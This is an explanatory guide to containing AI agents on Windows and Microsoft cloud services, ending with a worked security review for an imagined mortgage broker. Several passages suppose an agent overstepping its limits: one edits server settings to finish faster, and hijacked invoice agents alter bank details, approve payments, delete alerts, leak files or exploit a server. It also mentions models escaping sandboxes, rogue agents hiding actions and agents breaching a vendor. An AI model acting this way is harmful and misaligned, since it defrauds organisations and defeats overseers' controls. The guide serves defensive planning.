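Agents from many companies can use Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which OpenClaw adopted in June 2026. Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* (2026) describes MXC as a kit for software developers, not a product that organisations buy. The developer lists the files and network destinations a task needs, and Windows enforces the list while the agent works.

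Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent needs to change the site's code and may need to read the live server's settings, but it should not change those settings. Without a container, it might break the site by changing them to finish faster. If the agent runs in a container, Windows should block any attempt to change them. The list of permissions stays outside the container, so the agent can't give itself more access.

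In June Microsoft described two main kinds of isolation:

| | Process isolation | Session isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's programs run | In the employee's session | In a separate session, under a different account |
| What it separates | Files and network domains outside the policy | Desktop, clipboard, windows, input devices and other active sessions |
| Main threats | Generated code that reads, changes or sends more than the task requires | Fake windows, injected clicks and keystrokes, and data leaks between sessions |
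| Intended use | Coding agents that must respond quickly | Long tasks, and automation that needs its own desktop |

The threats in the second column arise because programs in the same session share a screen, a keyboard and a clipboard. A hostile program can draw a window that looks like a real security prompt, send keystrokes to another program, or read a password the employee has just copied. A separate session prevents most of these attacks.

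Process isolation works well for a script because the script must request each file from Windows. It works poorly for an agent that operates the screen, because the agent could still open a forbidden file in Excel, outside the container, and read it from a screenshot. MXC has settings for access to the clipboard and display, but an agent can't operate the screen without access to the display.

Session isolation is therefore the better design for these agents, but the June release supported only non-interactive sessions, which have no desktop for an agent to click on. Microsoft left interactive ones for later. The June version of Microsoft's project page listed further gaps on Windows:

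- Developers couldn't name folders that the agent must not open, only those that it could.
- They couldn't filter network traffic by site.
- Session isolation was experimental and needed a test version of Windows.

The page also warned that some generated policies were too permissive and that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary yet.

*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October. An organisation that wants to use it for a screen-operating agent should first confirm that its version supports interactive sessions. It should also ask the agent's vendor what runs inside the container, because "support for MXC" can mean that the developer contains the whole agent or only the code it generates. Millward lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the supported products, with Claude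 Code due to follow.

Process containers also share a copy of Windows with the employee's other programs. Microsoft noted in June that models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and it was planning very small virtual machines for riskier work. It also offers Windows 365 for Agents, which runs the agent on a separate cloud computer.

### Limits set by the organisation

A developer's container policy may allow more access than a customer wants. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) explains that organisations can set their own upper limit in Intune. An administrator marks each folder as denied, read-only or read-write, and decides whether the agent may connect to the network. When the agent requests a container, Windows grants the request if it stays within this limit. Otherwise, Windows denies it and returns enough information for the agent to request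 less access.

For example, a company could let an agent change files in a project folder but block it from the folder where programmers keep passwords. The option to block access to a folder closes one of the gaps in the June version.

The first version of the policy covers process containers and agents that Defender can identify, starting with the command-line versions of GitHub Copilot and Codex. Neither is mainly a screen-operating agent. The limit also applies only when an agent requests a container. Agents whose developers haven't adopted MXC don't, so the organisation has to control them another way.

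Burgerhout highlights a "learning and permissive mode", which shows what an agent does before the organisation enforces any limits. This is a sensible first step because few administrators know in advance which folders a coding tool uses.

### Agent identities and risk scores

A local Windows account applies to one computer. To control an agent across email, cloud files and business applications, an organisation needs an account that those services recognise. Microsoft Entra, the company's service for managing accounts and sign-ins, provides one through Entra Agent ID. Bertram (2026), in *Entra Agent IDs*, describes its four parts:

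- The blueprint is a template that defines the permissions for a type of agent. It also holds the credentials.
- The blueprint principal represents the template within one organisation and can create agent identities from it.
- The agent identity is the account the agent signs in with. It has no password or key and uses tokens obtained through the blueprint.
- The agent user account is an optional addition for systems that expect a user, such as mailboxes and Teams. It has no password either, and can't hold privileged administrator roles.

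This design leaves fewer secrets to protect, but each theft can do more damage, because anyone who steals a blueprint's credential can sign in as every agent made from it. If the accounts clerk's agent and the payroll agent share a blueprint, their separate identities offer little protection against that theft. Bertram recommends separate blueprints for agents that need different levels of trust, and no permanent credentials on any blueprint.

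In November Microsoft began extending Agent ID to agents from other platforms, including Salesforce, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, and expected to finish in December. Most of these agents run in the cloud. In October Microsoft had promised only that Entra would "soon" help distinguish the activity of agents on Windows devices from the user's.

An agent with its own identity can also have its own risk score. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) describes controls that score each agent and cut its access as the risk rises. In October, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) had announced new ways to contain agent risk as part of Microsoft 365 E7, a licence for large organisations. A preview in November added a continuously updated view of each agent's risk to Microsoft's main administration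 and security tools.

A separate account lets the security team restrict a suspicious agent without locking out the employee, which isn't possible when the agent uses the employee's own login. If a clerk's agent starts requesting hundreds of unrelated files, Entra can refuse its requests while the clerk keeps working. But an agent's risk score rises only after signs of trouble appear, so the agent may do some damage first. An agent that enters one false invoice may never look unusual enough to raise its score.

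### Refusing company data to a device

Risk scores apply to agents the organisation knows about. For agents it hasn't approved, Microsoft (2026) announced a public preview in November that joins Intune to Conditional Access. It works in four steps:

1. Intune collects a list of the applications installed on each Windows device.
2. The administrator adds the identifier of an unwanted application to a software compliance policy.
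3. If Intune finds that application on a device, it marks the device as noncompliant.
4. Conditional Access, if it requires a compliant device, refuses the device access to company data.

The employee can uninstall the application and ask for a new check straight away.

Organisations already use the same process for laptops with outdated software or no disk encryption, which Burgerhout considers an advantage because administrators understand it. But Burgerhout noted that Microsoft's summary of its conference announcements didn't explain what counts as an agent. According to Microsoft's guide, the policy detects installed applications rather than agents. It can't select editor extensions, npm packages or programs that run without installation. An employee who installs OpenClaw through npm could therefore keep full access to company data.

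The policy can also block too much. Claude's chat and Claude Cowork both run in Claude Desktop, so the policy can't allow one and block the other. The block applies to the whole device, even when the agent isn't running. KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* warns that a clerk who installed an AI application out of curiosity could lose access to email, files and Teams at once. It recommends using the feature to find applications first, then enforcing the rule, starting with a small group.

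Administrators must also turn on the application list, because devices don't report it by default. It covers only devices enrolled in Intune and joined to Entra, so a personal laptop may never appear in it. A Conditional Access rule that requires a compliant device can still keep such a laptop out.

### What is generally available

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Agent workspace | Preview for Windows Insiders, as of December 2025 |
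| Microsoft Execution Containers | Generally available on Windows 11 since October 2026 |
| Learning and permissive mode | Generally available, as of November 2026 |
| Intune limits on containers | Rolling out in November 2026; Burgerhout lists process container controls as a preview |
| Entra Agent ID | Generally available; some setup tools are in preview |
| Conditional Access for agents | In use without a preview label, as of November 2026; requires an E7 or Agent 365 licence |
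| Agent risk scores | Preview, as of November 2026 |
| Intune compliance policy for unapproved applications | Public preview, as of 5 December 2026 |

Agent 365, listed in the table, is Microsoft's system for managing agents. Bertram notes that an organisation buying it separately also needs at least an Entra P1 or Microsoft 365 E3 licence to use Conditional Access for agents. A small organisation may therefore be able to create agent identities but not afford the licences for all the rules that make them useful.

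### An accounts clerk's agent

Suppose an accounts clerk receives about 40 supplier invoices a week as PDFs. The clerk wants an agent to read each one and enter the supplier, date and amount in the accounts program as a draft. The clerk will check the drafts before anyone pays the invoices.

| Resource | The clerk's rights | What the task needs | Possible damage with the clerk's rights | Possible damage with only the task's rights |
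|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice folder | Read, change and delete | Read | Lost or altered invoices | Disclosure of the invoices |
| Other finance files | Read and change, including the salary sheet | None | Disclosure or loss of years of records | None |
| Accounts program | Create invoices, change suppliers' bank details, approve payments up to £2,000 | Create drafts | Payments to a criminal's account | False or incorrect drafts |
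| Mailbox | Read and send | None | Private messages leaked, false messages sent in the clerk's name | None |
| Payroll website | View staff records while signed in | None | Disclosure of bank details and salaries | None |
| Internet | Almost any site | The accounts program and the AI vendor | Files sent to a stranger | Data sent only through the two approved services |

Suppose one invoice contains a hidden message to the agent that the supplier has changed banks. With the clerk's rights, the agent could replace the account number, approve a payment of £1,900 and delete the email alerting the clerk to the change. All three actions would appear in the logs under the clerk's account. If the agent had its own account that could only create drafts, the accounts program would block the first two actions, and the agent would have no access to the mailbox. The logs would also show that the attempt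 to change the bank details came from the agent's account.

The agent needs its own limited account in the accounting program as well as in Windows. Windows can restrict access to the invoice folder, but the accounting program controls who may change bank details. If the clerk signs the agent in to that program with their own password, the agent gets all of the clerk's rights there, despite its separate Windows account. Some older programs may not offer limited accounts, or may charge for another user.

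The organisation must also check what the agent can access through its group memberships. If a shared folder is open to a group that contains all staff, and the agent's account is in that group, the agent can open the folder too. A quick test is to sign in with the agent's account and try to open a file it should not have access to, such as the salary sheet.

### Misuse of permitted rights

A separate account can't stop an agent from misusing the rights it needs for its work. The clerk's agent must be able to create drafts, so it can create a false one. A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction to enter £8,400 instead of £4,800. The agent would be using the correct account, folder and program, so neither Windows nor Entra would block the entry. The agent could also enter the wrong amount without an attacker, by misreading a blurred invoice.

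The agent can also leak any data it is allowed to read through any channel it is allowed to use. If suppliers can see the notes on their drafts, a hidden instruction could make the agent copy one supplier's prices into the notes on another's draft. A container would not prevent this if it lets the agent use the accounts program.

The remaining protection has to come from the business process. The accounts program could reject duplicate invoice numbers and hold any amount well above the supplier's usual bill. The clerk should compare each draft with the original PDF, not with the agent's summary, and someone else should approve large payments. Many finance offices already divide work this way to prevent fraud by staff. An agent account lets them apply the same division to the agent, as long as nobody later gives the account the right to approve its own drafts.

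## Windows 365 for Agents and the use of a separate machine and network

The accounts clerk's agent in the last example had its own account, but it still worked on the clerk's laptop and used the laptop's network connection. With Windows 365 for Agents, the agent works on a separate Windows computer in Microsoft's cloud. The organisation manages this computer and decides which internal systems it can reach. Microsoft made the service generally available in the week of 1 June 2026.

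Running the agent on a separate machine protects the files, logins and internal systems that machine isn't connected to, but does much less to protect the application the agent has to use.

### Why segmentation does little on a laptop

A traditional firewall filters traffic by source address, destination and port, a number that identifies a particular service on a computer. All programs on a laptop normally share one address, so the firewall can't distinguish the agent's requests from those of the clerk's browser. A rule that lets the clerk open the payroll site therefore also gives the agent access.

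The laptop also needs many connections. The clerk might use the finance application, payroll, the staff directory, several shared drives and a printer. The agent needs only the finance application and a folder of invoices, but the firewall rules have to allow everything the clerk uses. A virtual private network (VPN) connects a laptop at home to the company's network through an encrypted link. It usually serves every program on the laptop, so once the clerk connects, the agent can reach internal sites too.

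A tighter network segment would protect more, but it would keep the clerk from doing the rest of the job. Containers on the laptop can restrict an agent's code, and Claude Cowork's cloud sessions run code off the laptop, but neither limits what an agent can reach by clicking in the employee's own browser.

### How an agent gets a machine

Each machine is a Cloud PC, a virtual Windows desktop in Microsoft's cloud. An employee can have an ordinary Cloud PC permanently, but agents share a pool. According to Microsoft, an agent checks out a machine when it has work and returns it afterwards. Agents reach these machines through APIs, so an employee can't simply sign in to one and start Claude Cowork.

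Microsoft divides each session into five phases. For the invoice agent, they would work like this:

1. Prepare: an administrator creates the pool, chooses its region and the software its machines start with, and decides which agents may use it.
2. Acquire: the agent requests a machine, and Windows 365 reserves one.
3. Connect: the agent opens an authenticated channel to the machine. A person can open a second channel to watch the screen or take control.
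4. Act: the agent reads the screen, clicks and types until it has entered the invoices.
5. Release: Windows 365 closes the channels, resets the machine and returns it to the pool.

Microsoft says the reset returns the machine to its original state and destroys the session's credentials. A malicious program from Monday's invoices should therefore be gone by Tuesday. But the reset can't undo a false entry in the finance application or remove a file that the agent saved on a shared drive.

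A session can last for days, which delays the reset. Windows 365 ends a session after 30 minutes without a request from the agent, but any request restarts the timer. Microsoft suggests that a waiting agent request the screen size at intervals to keep its session open. An organisation can limit the damage from an attack by starting a new session for each batch of invoices.

Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026), published on 17 November, announced a private preview of persistent Cloud PCs for long-running agents. A machine that keeps its contents between tasks may also keep anything an attacker put there, so an organisation that adopts this version should review it separately.

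### Sign-in and records

The agent signs in with its own Entra agent user account. Microsoft ties the session's tokens to the Cloud PC, so an attacker who copies a token can't use it from another computer. The organisation can also set a Conditional Access rule that blocks the agent's account on any machine that doesn't meet its security settings. These measures protect against stolen logins but not against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent is already signed in.

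Microsoft describes four sources for tracing a request from the clerk to the agent's actions:

| Source | What it records |
|---|---|
| Agent 365 | The clerk's original prompt and the agent's work on the task |
| Entra sign-in logs | Sign-ins by the clerk and by the agent |
| Defender | Threats and security events during the session |
| Purview | The agent's use of data |

An administrator should check that the Defender sensor is installed, because Microsoft says only that an organisation can install it. Once installed, the sensor runs on the machine where the agent works, which avoids the blind spot that Cowork's local VM creates for a sensor on the laptop.

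*Windows 365 for Agents (W365A) Reference*, a governance guide, recommends that organisations testing the service collect a sample of records that links the person who made a request to the agent's activity. The sample would show whether an investigator can connect records from different sources.

### Computer use in Copilot Studio

Agents built in Copilot Studio can operate websites and Windows programs on these Cloud PCs. Lazrek (2026) announced the full release of this computer use feature on 13 May in *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available*.

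The agent can work in a browser hosted by Microsoft, on a Cloud PC from a pool, or on a Windows machine that the organisation supplies. Microsoft says the hosted browser can't reach internal systems, so it wouldn't suit an internal finance application. An organisation that supplies the machine has to arrange its own network segmentation and resets.

According to Microsoft's documentation from the preview in April, an organisation can store the agent's passwords in encrypted storage within Power Platform, the family of products that includes Copilot Studio, or in its own Azure Key Vault, a service for keeping passwords and keys. The agent's builder links each password to a website or program. The tool uses the password when the matching sign-in prompt appears, so the builder doesn't have to write it into the agent's instructions. The tool may not be able to fill in passwords in Java programs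 or programs displayed through Citrix, so a company with an old finance application should test this early.

Another setting determines whose credentials the tool uses on the machine. By default, it uses the builder's, and Microsoft warns that anyone who uses a shared agent with this setting can act with the builder's access on the machine. If a finance manager built the invoice agent and shared it with a trainee, the trainee could tell it to open files that only the manager may see. Giving the agent its own account with few rights would avoid this.

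The tool can operate any website or application unless the builder sets an allowlist. Even with an allowlist, the agent can open other sites, but it can't act on them. In Microsoft's example, an agent limited to Edge and microsoft.com can still open Bing from Edge's search bar, though it can't click anything there. This is a serious gap because the agent can leak data in the web address it opens. Microsoft also recommends restricting websites through Edge's own settings and removing unnecessary programs from the machine.

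A builder can name reviewers for the agent to contact if it detects suspicious instructions or needs more information. If nobody replies in time, the run stops. But the model determines when to send these requests, and Microsoft warns customers not to rely on them as a "safety fail-safe".

Microsoft's FAQ from June put the tool's success rate at about 80% on web tasks and 35% in desktop applications, though newer models may do better. The FAQ also says the tool isn't intended for financial transactions, which is another reason to limit the invoice agent to drafts. Microsoft's sample instructions for an invoice task tell the agent to submit the form with "no confirmation needed", which a finance office shouldn't copy.

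Copilot Studio also keeps a more useful record of screen operation than a Cowork transcript without images. According to Microsoft, the record includes session replay with screenshots, the position and time of each action, and the credentials used. The screenshots may contain confidential data. Microsoft says in its slide presentation *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio* that only the agent's owner can access them. But Pluto Security found in May that people with the System Customizer role, which organisations commonly give to developers, could read them across a whole Power Platform environment.

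### Network rules that follow the agent

A shared pool makes address-based firewall rules less useful. If the invoice agent used a Cloud PC at ten o'clock and a recruitment agent used the same one at eleven, a rule for that machine's address would give both agents the same access.

Global Secure Access, Microsoft's network security service, applies rules according to the account in use. A client program on the Cloud PC sends traffic to the service, which checks the account, device and current risk before letting the traffic through. The service has two parts, Private Access for internal systems and Internet Access for outside websites and cloud services (Microsoft, *Global Secure Access*, 2026). If the risk rises during a session, the service can reassess access in near real time instead of waiting for a token to expire.

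To make an internal system available, the organisation installs a connector on a server inside its network. Marcussen (2026), in *Windows 365 for Agents*, explains how an agent can then open an internal file share, an ability Microsoft put into preview in November:

1. The Cloud PC's request travels through Global Secure Access to the connector, which passes it to the file server.
2. Entra issues a Kerberos ticket, a temporary proof of identity that Windows servers accept. The ticket lists the agent's groups.
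3. The file server compares those groups with its existing access control list and allows or refuses the request.

The agent needs both a network path to a server and permission to open it. If an administrator adds the agent to the wrong group, it still can't open a server it has no path to.

Microsoft's client sends only selected traffic through the service and the rest directly to the network, so an organisation that sets up only Private Access has not restricted the agent's use of the internet. The firewall for traffic other than web browsing, which filters by destination, port and protocol, was still in public preview in November.

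If an agent and an employee use the same login on a laptop, a rule tied to the account can't separate them. Burgerhout reports that Microsoft is also extending Global Secure Access to approved agents on employee devices, and that this feature is in preview.

### A segmented invoice agent

Suppose the clerk's company has an old Windows finance program that has no API and stores its data on a server in the company's own data centre. The clerk saves the week's 40 invoices in a folder on an internal file server. The agent opens them on a Cloud PC and types the details into the finance program as drafts. The finance server uses port 5500.

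The company permits these connections:

| Source | Destination | Port | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud PC | Windows 365 and Copilot Studio | TCP 443 | Receive actions and return screenshots |
| Cloud PC | Entra, Intune, Defender and Purview | TCP 443 | Sign-in, settings and monitoring |
| Cloud PC | Global Secure Access | TCP 443 | Send traffic for the two internal servers |
| Connector | Global Secure Access | TCP 443 | Collect that traffic |
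| Connector | Internal name server | TCP and UDP 53 | Look up the servers' addresses |
| Connector | File server | TCP 445 | Read the invoices |
| Connector | Finance server | TCP 5500 | Create drafts |

A real list would need more Microsoft addresses, such as those for updates. The Cloud PC and the connector both use outbound connections, so the company doesn't have to allow incoming traffic from the internet into its network.

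It refuses everything else. Writing down the most important refusals gives the security team a list to test:

| Source | Destination | Port | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud PC | Payroll and personnel systems | All | The task doesn't need salaries or staff records |
| Cloud PC | Employees' laptops and other Cloud PCs | All | An attack could spread to them |
| Cloud PC | The company's bank | TCP 443 | The agent must not make payments |
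| Cloud PC | Webmail, file-sharing sites and all other websites | All | The agent could upload data there |
| Clerk's laptop | Cloud PC | TCP 445 and 3389 | File sharing and remote desktop would link the two machines |
| Connector | All other internal servers | All | An attacker might take over the connector |

The company's internal firewall treats the connector as the source of the agent's traffic. If the connector also serves remote staff, the firewall has to let it reach many more servers, and only Global Secure Access keeps the agent away from them. A connector used only for this agent lets the firewall enforce the limits as well.

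Port rules can't distinguish between folders. If the file server holds the salary sheet as well as the invoices, opening port 445 exposes both, so file permissions have to keep the agent out of the salary folder. As on the laptop, the agent should have read-only access to the invoices and a limited account in the finance application, which may be too old to accept a Kerberos ticket.

The company should confirm that Copilot Studio supports this whole arrangement. Marcussen creates the pool in Intune and installs the Global Secure Access client during set-up, but according to Microsoft's June overview, customers set up Copilot Studio's Cloud PCs in the Copilot Studio portal.

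### What a hijacked agent could still do

Suppose one invoice contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them all. It tries to open the payroll site, but its machine has no network route to that site. It then tries to upload the other invoices to a stranger's website, and Internet Access blocks the request. Both attempts might have succeeded from the clerk's laptop.

The agent can still misuse its permitted connections, for example by entering false drafts, as it could with a separate account on the laptop. It might also attack the finance server, because these Cloud PCs let agents run commands as well as click, and a port rule doesn't limit traffic to what the finance program's normal screens would send. If the old server has an unpatched flaw, a script on the Cloud PC could exploit it through port 5500. The company can reduce this risk by limiting which programs may run on the Cloud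 PC.

Data could leave through Microsoft's own cloud services. An attacker can open a Microsoft 365 account too, so letting the agent reach all of SharePoint or Outlook would repeat the weakness behind the January file theft. This agent needs neither service, so the company can leave both blocked. For an agent that does need them, the company should set tenant restrictions.

A Copilot Studio agent may also have tools that don't run on the Cloud PC. If the builder has added an email tool, the agent could read figures on the Cloud PC and email them from Copilot Studio, bypassing the Cloud PC's network rules. The simplest solution is to remove the tool. Microsoft also offers a version of Global Secure Access for Copilot Studio agents, which applies web, threat and file filters to their tool use.

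### Paths back to the laptop

A separate machine doesn't have the clerk's files, so somebody has to bring the invoices to it. As with Cowork, sharing a folder made for the task is safer than sharing the clerk's whole documents folder, even if the documents folder is already synchronised to the cloud. Files that the agent creates can also carry an attack back to the clerk's laptop, so the laptop should scan them like any other download.

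Remote desktop software can create a more direct path, because many such programs offer redirection, which shares the laptop's drives, clipboard or USB devices with the remote machine. If the company runs its agent on an ordinary remote desktop and the clerk connects with drive redirection on, the agent may be able to open files on the laptop. A shared clipboard could reveal a password the clerk has just copied. Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 365* (2026) lists redirection controls among October's updates. A company that uses an agent pool should check separately whether the channel for watching and taking control shares anything besides the screen, mouse and keyboard.

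The agent can also gain new rights when the clerk takes control. If the clerk signs in to the finance program with their own password to fix a problem, the agent may continue under the clerk's account. The clerk should sign out before handing back control, or end the session so that the reset removes the login.

### Cost and convenience

An agent on the laptop needs no extra computer. Topedia's *A new Pay-as-you-go meter for Windows 365 for Agents* gave an April preview price of $0.40 an hour for a Cloud PC, charged per task and rounded up to a full hour. If the agent entered all 40 invoices in one task of less than an hour, the machine would cost $0.40 a week. Running a separate task for each invoice would cost $16 a week, but a hostile invoice could no longer affect how the agent handled the next one.

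Copilot Studio's preview also charged five Copilot Credits, Microsoft's unit for AI billing, for each step the agent took. At eight steps per invoice, the week's work would use 1,600 credits.

Licences and set-up may well cost a small company more than the machine time. The internal connection requires Intune, Agent 365, a Private Access licence and a server for the connector. Somebody also has to install and update the finance program on the pool's machines. Since November, new customers have been able to pay for the Cloud PCs with Copilot Credits. Marcussen warns that with this payment method, an agent without a spending policy can't check out a machine, which can look like a fault in the agent.

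Running an agent locally is more convenient when a task needs many of the employee's files and logins. Moving an agent that sorts the clerk's mailbox to a Cloud PC would protect the laptop, but the agent would still need access to the mailbox. A separate machine works better for narrow, repetitive jobs. Advania, for example, describes an agent that used a Cloud PC to check product stock on a retailer's website, which needs no internal connection. Entering invoices requires more set-up but uses only one folder and one application. The clerk can also keep working on the laptop while the agent types.

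## A complete review of one imagined deployment

Suppose a mortgage broker with 200 employees wants a screen-operating agent on its Windows laptops. Customers email payslips, bank statements and passport copies, and staff type the figures into the websites of about 30 lenders. The firm expects each employee to give the agent about five tasks a day, or 1,000 in total. The agent would work in the employee's own Windows session, and its model would run on the vendor's servers.

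The reviewers map the data flows, classify the data the agent can reach, list accounts and open sessions, match each route to a control, test the controls, decide, and set triggers for a new review. The firm and all its figures are imaginary, but most of the questions come from published rules and guidance.

### Published rules and their status

Three universities offer practical starting points. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* includes a checklist for staff. Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, hosts the university's *Agentic AI Guidelines*. The University of Central Florida's IT department lists the most sensitive data that staff may put into each AI tool.

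OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, keeps lists of common risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced its list for agents. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries released the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. One of them, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), added its own advice on 20 August, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

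The US standards institute NIST is planning "control overlays" for agents. An overlay is a set of security controls from NIST's general catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, got its name in October, after an executive order required federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

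| Source | What a reviewer can use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UVM | Seven questions to answer before using an agent | "Early release", updated 31 August |
| Penn | Data limits by type of AI service; rules on sessions and logs | Undated recommendations with proposed policy wording |
| UCF IT | Highest data class for each tool | In use, with several tools still under review |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Ten risks to check for gaps | Final, December 2025 |
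| Australian Signals Directorate | Limits on tasks and privileges; isolation, approvals and incident plans | Final, May 2026 |
| Infosecurity Magazine, on the NCSC's advice | Network access denied by default, a separate identity and a way to halt the agent | Interim; formal guidance will replace it |
| NIST | No overlay for agents yet | Agent overlays only proposed; an outline exists for predictive AI |

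None of these documents binds a private mortgage broker, which must also follow data protection law and its financial regulator's rules.

### Map the data flows

The reviewer first asks whether the firm needs an agent. The six agencies recommend considering lower-risk options, including dropping low-value work. If some lenders accept a file exported from the broker's customer database, an ordinary import is more predictable than an agent, and the review no longer needs to cover those lenders.

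The reviewer follows one mortgage application from start to finish. The agent opens a customer's payslip and bank statement from a shared folder, reads the figures, types them into a lender's form and saves a draft. A mortgage adviser checks the draft and submits it. Screenshots and file contents go to the AI vendor, and the figures go to the lender. The agent may also leave a session history on the laptop and send a record of its actions to the firm's monitoring system. For each data flow, the reviewer notes what it contains, which account is used, where copies remain and who can delete them.

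The map must include incoming data, because it can carry hostile instructions. Nearly every document in this task comes from outside the firm. An attacker could pose as a customer and email a payslip that contains such instructions.

The reviewer then checks the map against a real run. The agent processes an invented customer's application on a test laptop while the firm's network tools record every destination. Someone must explain any address that isn't on the map before the review continues.

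### Classify the data the agent can reach

UVM tells staff to assume that an agent can reach whatever their account can reach, unless a technical control prevents it. The task needs two documents about one customer, but an adviser at the broker can open the files of all 40,000 customers. The reviewer therefore classifies everything within the adviser's reach:

- Public data: lenders' interest rates and lending criteria.
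- Internal data: procedures, letter templates and training material.
- Customer records: income, bank statements, identity documents and credit reports.
- Restricted data: card numbers, passwords, staff payroll and access to the firm's bank accounts.

Penn allows ordinary commercial AI accounts to receive only low-risk data. A service under a university contract may also receive moderate-risk data, but must not retain that data if it includes personal or student information. No agent may receive high-risk data.

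Even these permissions apply only when an agent uses an interface built for agents, which limits and logs its requests. Penn's proposed policy would forbid users from giving an agent their logged-in session. The broker's plan would break that rule, whatever the vendor's contract says.

Penn objects to retention because the university can't fully delete a person's data if the AI service keeps a copy. The broker has the same problem when a customer asks it to erase their records. Retention can also depend on the model. In June, PromptArmor recorded new terms under which Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its Fable model for 30 days, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had introduced an enterprise system that combines zero retention with automated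 monitoring for misuse. The broker should get the terms for its exact model and plan in writing.

Approval for one kind of sensitive data doesn't cover the others. UCF IT lists payment card, health and export-controlled data in separate columns and requires an assessment for each. If the broker's customers pay its fee by card, permission to process payslips doesn't cover their card numbers.

### List accounts and open sessions

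The reviewer sits with an adviser on a busy morning and writes down what is open on the adviser's screen, because a list compiled from job descriptions would leave out the lender's site that the adviser signed in to an hour ago.

| Account or session | Open that morning? | Worst available action | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared drive | Yes | Copy or delete any customer's files | Read two documents |
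| Customer database | Yes | Export all 40,000 records | Nothing |
| Lenders' websites | Four of 30 | Submit or withdraw applications | Save a draft on one site |
| Email | Yes | Send customer documents to anyone | Nothing |
| Saved passwords in the browser | Yes | Open most of the adviser's other accounts | Nothing |
| Staff portal | Yes | Change where the adviser's salary goes | Nothing |

The NCSC counts authenticated sessions, API keys and OAuth grants (permissions that let one service use another) as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do if something goes wrong. The keys and grants don't appear in a list of open windows, so the reviewer checks each account's page of connected applications.

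Penn requires a fresh login for Workday, its personnel system, and recommends considering the same for other sensitive systems. The broker could require one before anyone exports customer records or changes salary details. An agent in an open session would then need the employee's help to continue.

The broker shouldn't rely on websites to recognise the agent. Penn concludes that no detection method is foolproof and compares an agent on a user's own device to a malicious insider who also does legitimate work. It also argues that the owner of each system must be able to refuse agents. The broker therefore needs each lender's consent and, preferably, a separate login for the agent.

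### Match each route to a control

The reviewer now has enough information to propose a different design. The agent gets its own account, works on a separate machine, and can access only what the task requires.

| Route | Main control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens other customers' files | Read access to one folder, which holds one customer's documents at a time | Misuse of that customer's documents |
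| Screenshots go to the AI vendor | Only the task's windows open; no retention by the vendor | The vendor still processes customer data |
| Data goes to an unknown site | Network access denied except to the vendor and three lenders | Leaks through the permitted sites |
| Data leaves by email | No mailbox or email tool | Leaks through other routes |
| An add-on contains hostile instructions | Only add-ons that the firm has reviewed | A harmful update |
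| Wrong figures reach a lender | Drafts only, which an adviser checks | A careless check |

DLP provides a second layer for file uploads, but catches less of what the agent types or captures in a screenshot.

The reviewer can use the OWASP list to find gaps in the table. The table covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of privileges and compromised add-ons. It omits unexpected code execution, so the broker also removes the agent's command-line access. It also omits memory poisoning. If the agent remembers earlier tasks, an instruction in one customer's payslip could affect the next customer's application, so the broker turns memory off and starts a new session for each customer.

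The list also includes insecure communication between agents, failures that cascade through automated systems, and rogue agents that hide what they do or pursue their own aims. The first two matter little here because there is only one agent and a person checks its drafts. If the agent goes rogue, the broker depends on access limits, independent logs and the ability to stop the machine.

The remaining risk is misplaced human trust, in which a polished explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action. Gore left this out of the coding-agent tests because a lone researcher couldn't realistically simulate being deceived. The broker can test it by putting wrong figures into some drafts and counting how many the advisers catch.

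Someone at the firm must also decide which actions need approval. The six agencies say that system designers or operators should make this decision, never the agent. In this design, the agent has no permission to submit applications, so the model can't decide that one is safe to send.

### Check the vendor too

The broker's controls don't protect data that the vendor already holds. In October 2026, AI agents belonging to the security startup Cathedral found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached sales, personnel and IT systems, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

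Cathedral's agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on a Washington Post report, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages among the exposed data. Anthropic confirmed limited access but said its source code, model weights and users' conversations with Claude were safe. It also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, blocked the access the same day and found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

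The intrusion gives the broker no reason to think that customers' screenshots leaked. But a vendor's sales and support systems may hold contact names, contracts and troubleshooting messages, which would help a criminal write a convincing email to the broker. The reviewer should ask which outside programs connect to systems that hold the firm's data, whether support staff copy screenshots into their tickets, and how soon the vendor would report a breach. An ordinary software review covers most of these questions.

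Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting third-party applications to corporate systems is a huge problem for everyone. The broker should therefore ask the same questions about the applications it has connected to its own mailbox and customer database.

### Test the controls

The testers use invented customers and accounts that can't reach real data. They run each test twice with the same model, once in an employee's session on a laptop, as the firm first proposed, and once on the separate machine.

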